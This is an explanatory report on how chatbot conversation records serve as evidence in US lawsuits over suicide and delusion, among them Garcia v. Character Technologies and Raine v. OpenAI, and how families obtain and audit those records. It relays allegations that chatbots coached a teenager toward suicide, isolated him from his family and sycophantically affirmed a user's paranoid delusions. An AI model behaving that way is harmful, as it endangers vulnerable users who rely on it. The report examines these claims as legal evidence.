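# Chatbot Transcripts as Evidence in Lawsuits over Self-Harm

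## The lawsuits and what a chatbot record contains

Since October 2024, families and users in the United States have sued the companies behind two chatbots, Character.AI and ChatGPT, alleging that long conversations with them encouraged suicide, self-harm or delusion. A chatbot is a program that converses in text. These two run on large language models, which are systems trained on a vast amount of writing to continue whatever text they receive. Usually nobody else was present for the conversations, so the plaintiffs rely on the transcript, the written record of what the user and the chatbot said to each other, in order. Lawyers and researchers count a transcript in turns, where a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot.

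Both sides in these lawsuits rely on chatbot transcripts. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, built their case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on their son's conversations with it. OpenAI replied in court that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

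### The two main cases

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had used Character.AI for ten and a half months. Users of the app talk to chatbots, which the company calls Characters, presented as fictional people, celebrities or professionals. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in October 2024. She named as defendants the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, their former employer, which rehired them in 2024. The court's *Order* (2025) lists her claims: product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

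Garcia amended her complaint on November 9, 2024, and Character Technologies moved to dismiss it on January 24, 2025, according to the docket dates in her written testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025). Judge Anne Conway heard argument in April 2025 and in May let all but one of the claims go forward. Character Technologies then asked her for permission to appeal immediately on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. FIRE, a free-speech organization, supported the request and describes it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. No higher court had ruled on the question when the case ended. On January 7, 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms not given in the court documents. The founders were also parties to the agreement, Duffy reported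 in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, when it ran on GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and coached him toward suicide, and that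 OpenAI had cut short its safety testing and removed safeguards before his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It points to more than 100 replies that directed him to seek help, and to his statements in the chats that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

On November 6, 2025, Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had brought Garcia's suit, filed seven more cases against OpenAI in California courts, according to Tech Justice Law. Eight days later they asked for one judge to handle those seven together with Raine. Five of the eight cases concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog. The plaintiffs in the other three are survivors. The blog rightly warns that the request is a partisan document.

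OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) of February 3, which covers twelve cases under the number JCCP 5431. The letters stand for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, California's procedure for bringing related suits from different counties before a single judge. Each suit keeps its own plaintiffs and its own facts. (A report in the legal press, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), counted thirteen. The extra one may be a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.)

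The proceeding included about two dozen suits by late July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more in litigation that could run for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By December 1 there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

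Other suits are outside the proceeding. The Daily Journal reported that a federal judge refused to halt a wrongful-death case that shares some facts with the proceeding, reasoning that the risks a company knew about may differ between harm to others and self-harm. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these as separate filings with large identical passages.

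As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases had no reported trial date, verdict or ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. The product question matters because under strict liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from that rule. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that California law on this point is unsettled even for social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features that harmed young users, but that case involved no chatbot, and negligence is a separate theory that requires proof of carelessness. The Raines have pleaded both strict liability and negligence, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would not by itself end their case.

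### How far each stage tests the evidence

The early stages of a lawsuit do little to test the evidence. A suit begins with the complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out allegations that have not yet been proven. The defendant may then move to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff should lose even if every factual allegation is true. The judge therefore assumes the allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, and decides only whether they would support a plausible legal claim.

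Conway's May 2025 ruling in Garcia followed that rule. Garcia alleged that Google had access to Character.AI's user data, including her son's. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the related claim proceed but said later evidence might show the allegation to be untrue. Garcia also alleged that Google's own researchers had warned of the dangers of such models, and the court found this enough to suggest that Google knew of the defect. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says the court could not at that stage consider Google's evidence about what it had since done to correct the problem. Conway likewise quoted several conversations from the complaint, and no one had to prove that they were complete, that they were typical of the rest, or that they had changed what Setzer did.

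The judge did decide questions of law. She held that the makers of Character.AI owed users a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output is speech. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Setzer, whose mother was not present for it. She treated Character.AI as a product, but only so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

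That last limit restricts how plaintiffs can use transcripts, which consist almost entirely of expression. Under this ruling, a reply supports a product liability claim only if it is evidence of a design choice; showing that the reply was terrible is not enough. Conway's examples of such choices were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of any way to report a problem, the human mannerisms programmed into the Characters, and the lack of a setting to block indecent content. A transcript can show some of these, such as when a Character hesitates and stammers like a person, but a plaintiff has to prove the others from the company's own documents.

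California judges make much the same assumption when ruling on a demurrer. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) accepted the bare allegation that Uber's app is a product and left proof to a later motion or to trial. If Schulman overruled a demurrer from OpenAI on that basis, he would likewise not be deciding whether the allegation is correct.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must give the other its relevant records, but the court does not yet weigh them as evidence. In a chatbot case, discovery is the plaintiffs' main way to get records that never appeared on the user's screen. The lawyers who sought coordination in San Francisco expected it to involve terabytes of data. In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce tens of millions of ChatGPT logs in a copyright case, according to Law360's *Authors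 Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*, which suggests how broad such orders can be.

Judges and juries consider the evidence only after that. A judge may grant summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial, if no reasonable jury could decide it the other way. The judge also decides which records a jury may see. At trial, the jury decides what those records prove.

Garcia survived the motion to dismiss but settled before any judge or jury weighed the conversations. Raine has gone further in that OpenAI has answered the allegations and has itself submitted chat transcripts to the court. But Murphy's February order paused the coordinated cases until a new judge took over, barring discovery motions and challenges to the complaints. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over discovery responses already in dispute. Raine remains in pretrial, with no reported finding about what the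 transcripts show.

### The parts of a chatbot record

The term "transcript" covers two sets of records. The user-side copy contains the conversations as they appear on the user's device, in the user's account, or in an export of that account. The company-side record is what the provider stores, which can include data the user never sees. The table lists the main parts. Its last column describes the usual arrangement, because products differ and companies change them often.

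| Part of the record | What it is | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The messages and replies, in order | Yes |
| Timestamps | The date and time of each turn | Often only in an export of the account |
| Uploaded images | Photographs or screenshots the user sent | Yes, though a plain-text copy leaves them out |
| Regenerated or edited turns | Second attempts at a reply, and messages rewritten after sending | In part; the screen usually shows one version at a time |
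| Saved memory | Notes about the user carried from one conversation to the next | In part; a list of notes may be visible, but not which of them shaped a given reply |
| Hidden instructions | Text the provider places ahead of the conversation to steer the model | No |
| Model version | The exact release of the model that wrote a reply | Usually only a general name, such as GPT-4o |
| Safety scores | A program's estimate that a message contains a type of content, such as self-harm | No |

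Each time a user sends a message, the software assembles a block of text containing the provider's instructions, perhaps some saved notes about the user, as much of the earlier conversation as will fit, and the new message. The model writes its reply as a continuation of the whole block, but someone reading the transcript naturally takes it as a response to the new message alone. An affectionate reply to a flat question may therefore seem unprompted when a hidden instruction or a note saved weeks earlier accounts for it. In a very long conversation, the oldest turns may no longer fit, so the user may refer to something that is no longer in the block.

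Character.AI users can also create a custom Character by writing its name, description and definition, and can adopt a "persona," an identity that affects how Characters respond. Setzer used at least two personas, with names fitted to the *Game of Thrones* characters he talked to. Garcia alleged that custom Characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data, whatever the user types in. Conway noted that it is uncertain how much a persona shapes the conversation. An analyst would want the text of each persona and definition, because without it they couldn't tell how much of a Character's manner the user had asked for.

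Regenerated replies raise a similar question about authorship, because the screen may show only the reply the user kept. The user may have rejected three gentle replies before keeping a harmful fourth, or may have asked for a new reply because the first was harmful and upsetting. In either case, someone reading only the visible conversation could draw the wrong conclusion.

Hidden instructions can be hard to locate. The Raines allege that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" on the user's part, and that this overrode a safeguard meant to steer suicidal users toward help. A company can put such an instruction in the text that precedes a conversation or build it into the model during training. The company's record of the conversation would contain the instruction only if it was in that text; otherwise, the proof would be in training documents.

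The model version matters when comparing cases. The lawyers who petitioned the San Francisco Superior Court wanted one judge for their eight cases partly because, they argued, all eight involve the same product and even the same version. If they are right, evidence about how that version behaved is relevant to all eight. But a name like GPT-4o can cover a series of updates, so two users who saw that name a few months apart may have been talking to models that behaved differently.

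Safety scores bear on what the company knew or could have known. They come from a safety classifier, a program that estimates how likely each message is to contain a certain type of content. The Raines allege that OpenAI's system repeatedly flagged their son's messages and that the company did nothing. Only the company's records, not the transcript, can show how the classifier scored those messages at the time and whether any person or program acted on the scores.

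The timestamps listed in the table matter because many arguments in these cases depend on the order of messages and the time between them. People easily introduce errors when they copy dates by hand. Conway's order puts Setzer's last exchange in February 2025, four months after his mother had sued over his death. The year should plainly be 2024, and the mistake is harmless in a ruling on legal questions. In an analysis of how a conversation changed from week to week, a similar error could reverse the order of events.

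### Cumulative influence

The plaintiffs mostly describe cumulative influence, an effect on a person's beliefs or conduct that builds up over many exchanges and cannot be seen in any one of them. The San Francisco petition alleges that ChatGPT's design produced it. The features it lists include a persistent memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, pressure to keep a conversation going, constant availability, and heightened sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. None of these would be alarming in a single reply, and any harm they do comes from repetition.

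A tone that sets in early tends to persist, plausibly because the model writes each reply from text that includes the earlier turns. When a user writes in a despairing or romantic style and the model matches it, both messages become part of the text it uses to write the next reply. Saved memory can carry the pattern into a new conversation, and the user remembers the earlier exchanges either way.

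A long record can reveal such a pattern because it allows comparison across time. Suppose a user mentions friends in thirty of their first hundred messages but only two of their last hundred, while the number of replies presenting the chatbot as the one who really understands them rises from one in the first hundred to twenty in the last hundred. Read alone, any of those replies might seem like clumsy kindness. The change is visible only when someone compares counts from both ends of the record, and only dated messages can show whether the chatbot's replies or the user's messages changed first.

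Short excerpts cannot show how typical they are of the whole record. Conway's order reproduces three of Setzer's exchanges, sixteen turns in all, from ten and a half months of use. His mother's lawyers chose to highlight these turns, as lawyers should in a complaint. They are enough to show that the app produced certain replies, but not how often it did so or what the conversations were like on ordinary days.

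A trend in a transcript doesn't show what caused it. A person whose depression is deepening will probably write darker messages to any chatbot, and a model that matches tone will then give darker replies. The transcript may look much the same as one in which the chatbot made the user's depression worse. OpenAI's defense in Raine depends on that possibility, since it argues that the boy's suicidal thoughts began years before he opened the app.

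The transcript also records only the conversation, so a plaintiff who wants to show that the person's conduct changed needs evidence from the rest of their life as well. Garcia's complaint drew on her son's journal, his withdrawal from the basketball team, his school performance and his treatment by a therapist, who had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. According to Garcia, the therapist did not know that he was using Character.AI and blamed social media.

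## Obtaining the conversations after a death or crisis

A user who survives a crisis can normally download the conversations from their own account. When the user has died, relatives must first discover that the conversations exist and then get past the user's passwords. They usually start with the phone, because they have no reason yet to suspect that a chatbot was involved. If the phone is locked or shows only some of the conversations, they can try the account, then the company, the police and finally a court.

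### The phone and the account

Matthew and Maria Raine found their son's conversations by chance. In *Written Testimony* for a US Senate hearing, Raine (2025) recalled that the couple got into Adam's phone about a week after he died, expecting to find bullying or some trouble on social media. His father thought the text messages might hold clues, but he found the clues in the ChatGPT app, which lists a user's past chats, according to the Oman Observer. WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reports that the parents had not known their son was in a suicidal crisis. If the phone had stayed locked or Adam had deleted the chats, they might never have had a reason to sue. In *Questions for the Record*, his later written answers to senators, Raine (2025) called that possibility an outrage.

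Megan Garcia learned of her son's attachment to a Character.AI chatbot only after his death, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Her complaint included screenshots of some of the exchanges. Screenshots are quick to take and preserve replies as the user saw them, but they capture only what fit on the screen and often omit the time of each message.

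An unlocked phone can hold useful evidence outside the chatbot app. Messages to friends, photographs and notes may show what the user was doing on the day of a particular conversation. The phone is a less reliable source for the conversations themselves, because chatbot apps generally keep them on the company's servers and load them over the internet. Once the app has logged out, the phone may show very little of them. The passcode is the most obvious obstacle, because repeated wrong guesses can lock a phone permanently, and some owners set their phones to erase everything after too many failed attempts.

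If the family can still get into the account, an export is better than screenshots. It provides the remaining conversations as data files, with dates, so an analyst can search and count them. ChatGPT has sent export download links to the account's email address, so the family may also need access to that email. Many accounts also require a code sent to the user's phone, so canceling a dead relative's phone line too soon could lock the family out. An export omits conversations the user deleted and most of the company's own records, including safety scores.

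Relatives who log in to an active account can accidentally damage the evidence. If a grieving parent asks the chatbot what it told their child, the question and reply become part of the record, and the software may add to its saved notes about the user. The family would do better to request the export first and not send the chatbot any messages.

### Asking the company

Relatives who cannot open the account can ask the company for the conversations. The best-known refusals came from OpenAI, and one followed a killing that left two estates with an interest in the same conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. That December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's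 estate, sued in federal court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

The bank had some of the conversations only because Soelberg had published them. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that his YouTube profile included several hours of video in which he scrolled through his chats. In those chats ChatGPT affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him, but they contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. The bank alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full history and, according to Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025), that the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement.

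The bank therefore had to build its complaint on the conversations Soelberg chose to post, presumably those with replies that pleased him. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* quotes the bank's lawyer, Jay Edelson, predicting that the chat logs would document the chatbot's role "in detail," but the bank did not have the full history when he said so. The videos may be fair evidence of how ChatGPT responded to Soelberg's delusions in general, but they are much weaker evidence about the last days before the deaths, which matter most to the bank's claim.

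A woman suing as Jane Doe met a similar refusal in April 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT fed a former boyfriend's delusions, and that he stalked her and used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her. When a court ordered his release from custody, her lawyers asked OpenAI for his chat logs. OpenAI agreed only to suspend his account and take some steps against new ones, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

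Both accounts of refusal come from Edelson's firm, which also represents the Raines, so they are one-sided. Neither requester represented the user. The bank represented the user's victim, and Doe was the user's alleged target, so OpenAI had an obvious privacy reason to hesitate. Neither case shows how the company would respond to a dead user's parents or executor, whose position is stronger. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users own what they type and, as between them and the company, the replies. An executor can argue that this property passed to the estate. However, ownership of the text does not automatically oblige OpenAI to supply a copy, and the company may argue that federal law forbids it from doing so.

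### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages that people leave with outside companies. It bars two kinds of business from disclosing the contents of customers' communications: those that offer the public a way to send or receive electronic messages, such as email providers, and those that offer the public computer storage or processing. The bar applies only to providers, so a mother who finds messages on her son's phone can give them to her lawyer.

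The Act lets police obtain contents with a warrant, and a provider may volunteer them to the government if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. A provider may also disclose contents with the lawful consent of the sender or recipient or, for a storage or processing service, the subscriber. The Act has no exception for subpoenas in private lawsuits, and courts have generally refused to create one. In a dispute over email, lawyers instead seek the messages from the account holder, whom a judge can order to download them or consent to their release.

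The Act probably does not cover conversations with a chatbot. A person who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own system, not using it to reach somebody else. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon did not become a communications provider merely by receiving messages from its customers. The same reasoning would put a chatbot company outside the first category. Even if a court disagreed, OpenAI is arguably the recipient of everything a user types, and a recipient may consent to disclosure.

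The second category fits better. The Act's description of a processing service covers material "created by means of computer processing" from what the customer sent, which reasonably describes a chatbot's reply. But Congress limited that protection to providers that hold the material solely to store or process it for the customer and have no authority to access it for other services. OpenAI's default settings have allowed it to train models on consumer conversations, and Garcia has accused Character Technologies of training on her son's.

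A California appeals court relied on that limit in *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a criminal case in which a defendant sought a dead man's social media messages. It held that Snap and Meta had lost the Act's protection because they could use customers' messages for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision. Under the appeals court's argument, the more a chatbot company uses conversations, the harder it is for the company to claim that the Act bars it from disclosing them. The argument could also produce odd results, such as stronger protection for a user who had switched off training than for one who never found the setting.

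### Who can consent for a dead user

If the Act applies, a family needs someone who can consent in the dead person's place. The leading case is *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017). John Ajemian died in a cycling accident in 2006 and left no will. His brother and sister, whom a probate court had appointed as personal representatives to settle his estate, asked for the contents of his Yahoo email account. Yahoo argued that the Act required consent from John himself.

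The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts disagreed. It held that personal representatives can give lawful consent on a dead user's behalf, even if the user never expressed a wish. But the Act permits, rather than requires, a company to disclose contents with consent, so the ruling meant only that the Act didn't prevent Yahoo from handing them over. Eleven years after John Ajemian's death, the court sent the case back for a decision on whether Yahoo's terms of service let it refuse anyway.

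*Ajemian* binds only Massachusetts courts. In an earlier California case, the family of Sahar Daftary, who had died in England, subpoenaed Facebook in 2012 for records that they thought would show her state of mind in her last days. A federal judge held that the Act barred the subpoena. He did not decide whether the family could consent to disclosure on her behalf, but noted that Facebook was free to conclude that they could. The family therefore had to rely on Facebook to release the records voluntarily.

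Nearly every state, including California and Florida, has adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law that ranks the sources of a dead user's wishes about their data. A choice made through the company's own online tool comes first, such as the Google setting that lets people name someone to receive their data. A will or similar document comes next. If the user left neither, the company's terms of service apply.

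Under the model law, a representative seeking the contents of communications must normally show that the user consented or get a court order for disclosure. The representative sends a written request with a death certificate and proof of appointment, and the company then has 60 days to comply. The company may ask for a court finding that disclosure would not violate the Stored Communications Act, and it may charge a reasonable fee. It need not supply anything the user had deleted.

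This scheme works poorly for teenagers. Setzer and Adam Raine were both under 18, and in most states a minor cannot make a valid will. Unless a teenager has used an online tool, their parents will probably have to go to a judge. Being plaintiffs in a wrongful death suit may not be enough to get the conversations either. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) records that the Raines sued as Adam's "successors-in-interest," a status that lets close heirs in California pursue a dead person's legal claims. The digital-estate law refers mainly to personal representatives, so a company could insist that a probate court appoint the parents separately.

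Families have one promising argument that neither *Ajemian* nor the Daftary case tested. The model law's strict rule, which requires the user's consent, covers only communications held by providers that the Stored Communications Act regulates. The representative can generally obtain a dead person's other digital property unless the user prohibited disclosure. If a chatbot conversation falls outside the federal Act, it should also fall outside the strict state rule. A company that told one court the Act does not cover its chatbot would then struggle to demand proof of a dead user's consent in another. The model law also treats a representative with authority over a dead person's phone or computer as an authorized user of the files stored on it, which gives some legal protection to relatives who search a device.

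### Police and coroners

Police often take a phone after a sudden death, sometimes before the family has looked at it. They may have software that can get past a passcode or recover deleted data, and in the United States they can use a warrant to demand the conversations from the chatbot company. They are investigating whether anyone committed a crime, and once they have ruled that out, they may have little reason to read months of chatbot conversations. Relatives may have no right to a copy while the case is open.

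Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Lebanon's Internal Security Forces examined his devices, and his relatives say they heard nothing for three months, according to Focal News. His father, Charbel Habib, reached American lawyers, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco that October. By December the family had at least some of his conversations with ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) quotes the father's count of 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" across three sessions.

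Such a delay matters because a family that does not know about the conversations cannot ask the company to preserve them. Foreign police who want the company's record would usually have to ask American authorities for help, either under a treaty or by a formal request between governments. Examining the boy's devices would give the Lebanese investigators at most the user's copy.

Police findings can also enter a lawsuit secondhand. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs, says in a press release that the investigation found no family or emotional cause for the death. If the police report contains that finding, it would help the plaintiffs answer a defense based on earlier troubles at home. The finding's value would depend on what the investigators examined and whether they were qualified to judge a teenager's state of mind.

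A coroner or medical examiner decides how a person died and may collect a phone for that purpose, but can rule a death a suicide without accounting for everything that influenced the person. British law allows a wider inquiry when a child has died, in which a coroner can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to demand information from online services covered by the Online Safety Act.

Other officials can also demand records. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced in April 2026 that his office would subpoena OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Such a subpoena can obtain internal documents that relatives could not get by asking. But it serves the state's investigation, so the affected families may see the results only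 if the state publishes them or sues. Prosecutors do not always have the logs either. Doe's lawyers alleged, without direct knowledge, that OpenAI had not assisted the criminal case against her former boyfriend.

### Court orders

A family must sue to gain the right to demand both the conversations and the company-side record through discovery. California does not allow people to use its pre-lawsuit discovery procedure to find out whether they have a claim, so relatives without a transcript may lack the facts they need for a complaint that would entitle them to it.

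Discovery usually takes months, but Doe's case shows that a court can act quickly in an emergency. She sued OpenAI on April 9, 2026, the day after a court ordered the man's release, and her lawyers applied for emergency orders on April 10. They asked for his complete chat logs and account activity records, and for early discovery of OpenAI's internal communications about him. OpenAI's safety system had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025, and the company had deactivated and then restored it. The lawyers argued that only OpenAI held the records and that Doe needed the logs to judge what he was planning.

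Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on Monday, April 13. He ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing on May 6 and to give copies of the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by Friday, April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The deadline fell eight days after she sued. Judging by that deadline, OpenAI could apparently retrieve one user's conversations within days, which weakens any suggestion that doing so is a large technical task.

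A bereaved family would find it harder to get a court to act as quickly. Kahn was dealing with a living man whom Doe described as an immediate danger, and California judges weigh the harm that might occur while a case is pending. After a death, the family usually cannot point to a comparable threat. Their best argument for urgency is that records might disappear, and a judge can address that risk by ordering the company to preserve them without handing them over yet.

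OpenAI has fought disclosure on a much larger scale in the copyright litigation over its training data. In November 2025 it told the court that no judge would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages and that ChatGPT logs should be treated the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objections and upheld an order to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The law firm Anderson Kill explains that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, excluded temporary and deleted chats, and had to be kept confidential by the recipients.

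That sample would not help a family looking for one person's conversations, because OpenAI removed the names. But the order makes it harder to argue that chatbot logs are too private for civil discovery. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's comparison to Gmail, since the Stored Communications Act would normally prevent Google from releasing the contents of customers' email in a private lawsuit. Kahn's order supports the same conclusion, but an emergency ruling made at a single hearing carries little weight as precedent on how to read a federal statute.

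In the Soelberg litigation, two courts may have to decide who sees the same records, because Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to halt the federal case while the bank's case continues in state court. Lyons, unlike the bank, can offer consent on the user's behalf. If OpenAI produces the full history to her under a confidentiality order, the bank may still have to persuade the state court to order a second production, or get permission to share the first. A confidentiality agreement like the one the bank says OpenAI invoked would not by itself defeat such a demand, because private parties cannot use a contract to keep evidence from a court, though a judge may limit who reads it.

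Megan Garcia told senators in September 2025 that she had learned through her lawsuit of further statements her son made in the minutes before he died (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). Her lawyers had reviewed the statements and referred to them in court papers opposing the founders' motions to dismiss. Garcia, a lawyer herself but the client in this case, was not allowed to read them because Character Technologies had claimed them as confidential "trade secrets." She asked Congress to guarantee that companies could not use such claims to keep parents from their children's data.

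Federal judges can restrict access to trade secrets and other confidential business information that a party hands over in discovery. In practice, the company often marks documents as confidential when it produces them, and the other side must object if it disagrees, so the label may reflect only the company's opinion. The law protects a trade secret because its commercial value depends on competitors not knowing it. Hidden instructions or the workings of a safety classifier could meet that test, but a 14-year-old's last messages seem unlikely to, unless the document containing them also revealed something about the system. In that case, the company could have blacked out the technical parts.

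The restriction can also weaken the analysis, because lawyers who are allowed to read the messages but not show them to the family have to interpret them without the people who knew the child best. A parent may recognize a nickname, a reference to a quarrel at school or a phrase the child used only as a joke, where a lawyer or hired expert would have to guess.

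## Checking for deletions, edits and missing records

Megan Garcia and the Raines each started with the messages left on a teenager's phone or in his account. Nothing in those messages shows where the user deleted a conversation, and a reply that the user rewrote can look just like an original. So before anyone counts or interprets the messages, someone has to work out what is missing and whether the chatbot wrote the remaining replies.

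### What happens to a deleted conversation

ChatGPT keeps ordinary conversations until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, current in November 2026, a deleted conversation disappears from the user's view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it during that time, but a copy may still exist, and a court could order the company to keep it. The copy may be gone before the 30 days are up. OpenAI gave the same limit in June 2025 and also applied it to users who delete their whole account. Relatives who close a dead person's account may therefore cause every conversation in it to be permanently deleted within 30 days.

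OpenAI may keep a deleted conversation longer than usual if security or a legal obligation requires it. It also does not promise to erase a conversation that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. The words might then survive in the company's systems, but nobody could easily find them by searching for the user.

OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* explains that archiving a conversation removes it from the main list but, unlike deletion, keeps it in the account. A family that sees a short list of chats should therefore check the archive before concluding that someone deleted the rest.

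A temporary chat, which the user has to choose before starting, doesn't enter the chat history unless the user saves it. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, these chats add nothing to ChatGPT's saved memory, but they can use existing memories if the user leaves personalization on. A reply in a temporary chat could therefore refer to something intimate that the user said weeks before, even though the chat left no trace in the account. A user who wanted to hide a conversation from their parents would have good reason to choose this mode.

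Character.AI has let users delete individual messages, rewind a conversation to an earlier point, or delete a whole chat. Removing single messages can mislead a reader more than deleting everything, because a reply may then seem to answer the wrong message. The company's privacy policy has set no fixed deadline for erasing deleted data comparable to OpenAI's 30 days, so a family would have to ask what the company still holds.

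### Auditing the record

An audit compares the user's copy of the conversations with the company's record and looks for outside signs of conversations missing from both. The auditor should work from a duplicate and leave the original export unchanged.

1. List every account and every chatbot the person used. Sign-up emails, saved passwords, app-store receipts and browser history can reveal a second account or a rival product. On Character.AI the list should include every Character, since Garcia found that her son had talked to several, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*.
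2. Match the two copies message by message. ChatGPT's export has given each message an identifier, along with the identifier of the message before it. If a message points to a predecessor that isn't in the file, something is missing from that conversation.
3. Chart the number of messages per day and look for breaks. Compare any silent period with the phone's own log of time spent in each app, which does not depend on whether the conversations survive. Phones often keep detailed usage logs for only a few weeks, so this is a job for the first days.
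4. Collect images, voice recordings and saved memories, and check whether each one belongs to a conversation in the file.
5. Ask the company for its log of events on the account, including deletions, edits, regenerated replies, suspensions and safety scores.

The second step cannot detect the deletion of a whole conversation. ChatGPT's identifiers are long random strings rather than consecutive numbers, so a deleted conversation leaves no gap. An export can therefore pass every internal check even when half of what the user wrote is missing.

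That is why the files and memories in the fourth step matter. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete files the user saved separately, so a photograph sent in a deleted conversation may still exist. A saved memory about a breakup that no surviving message mentions would suggest that a conversation is missing, but it wouldn't prove it, because the user might have typed the memory into the settings. Investigators who have only the person's computer may not find the uploads there. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, files uploaded through the ChatGPT program for Apple computers go to OpenAI's servers. The original of an uploaded picture may still be in the phone's photo library, with its own date.

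Voice sessions need separate checks because the software that turns speech into text can transcribe words incorrectly. ChatGPT has stored the audio with the transcript for as long as the conversation stays in the account. If the recording survives, the auditor should listen to it wherever the exact words matter. The audio may also include a laugh or a long silence that the transcript leaves out.

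The company's event log can reveal conversations whose text no longer exists. If a deletion record or safety score outlasts its message, it shows that there was a message, and when. A score also gives some idea of the content, but classifiers make mistakes, and even a high score doesn't show the exact words.

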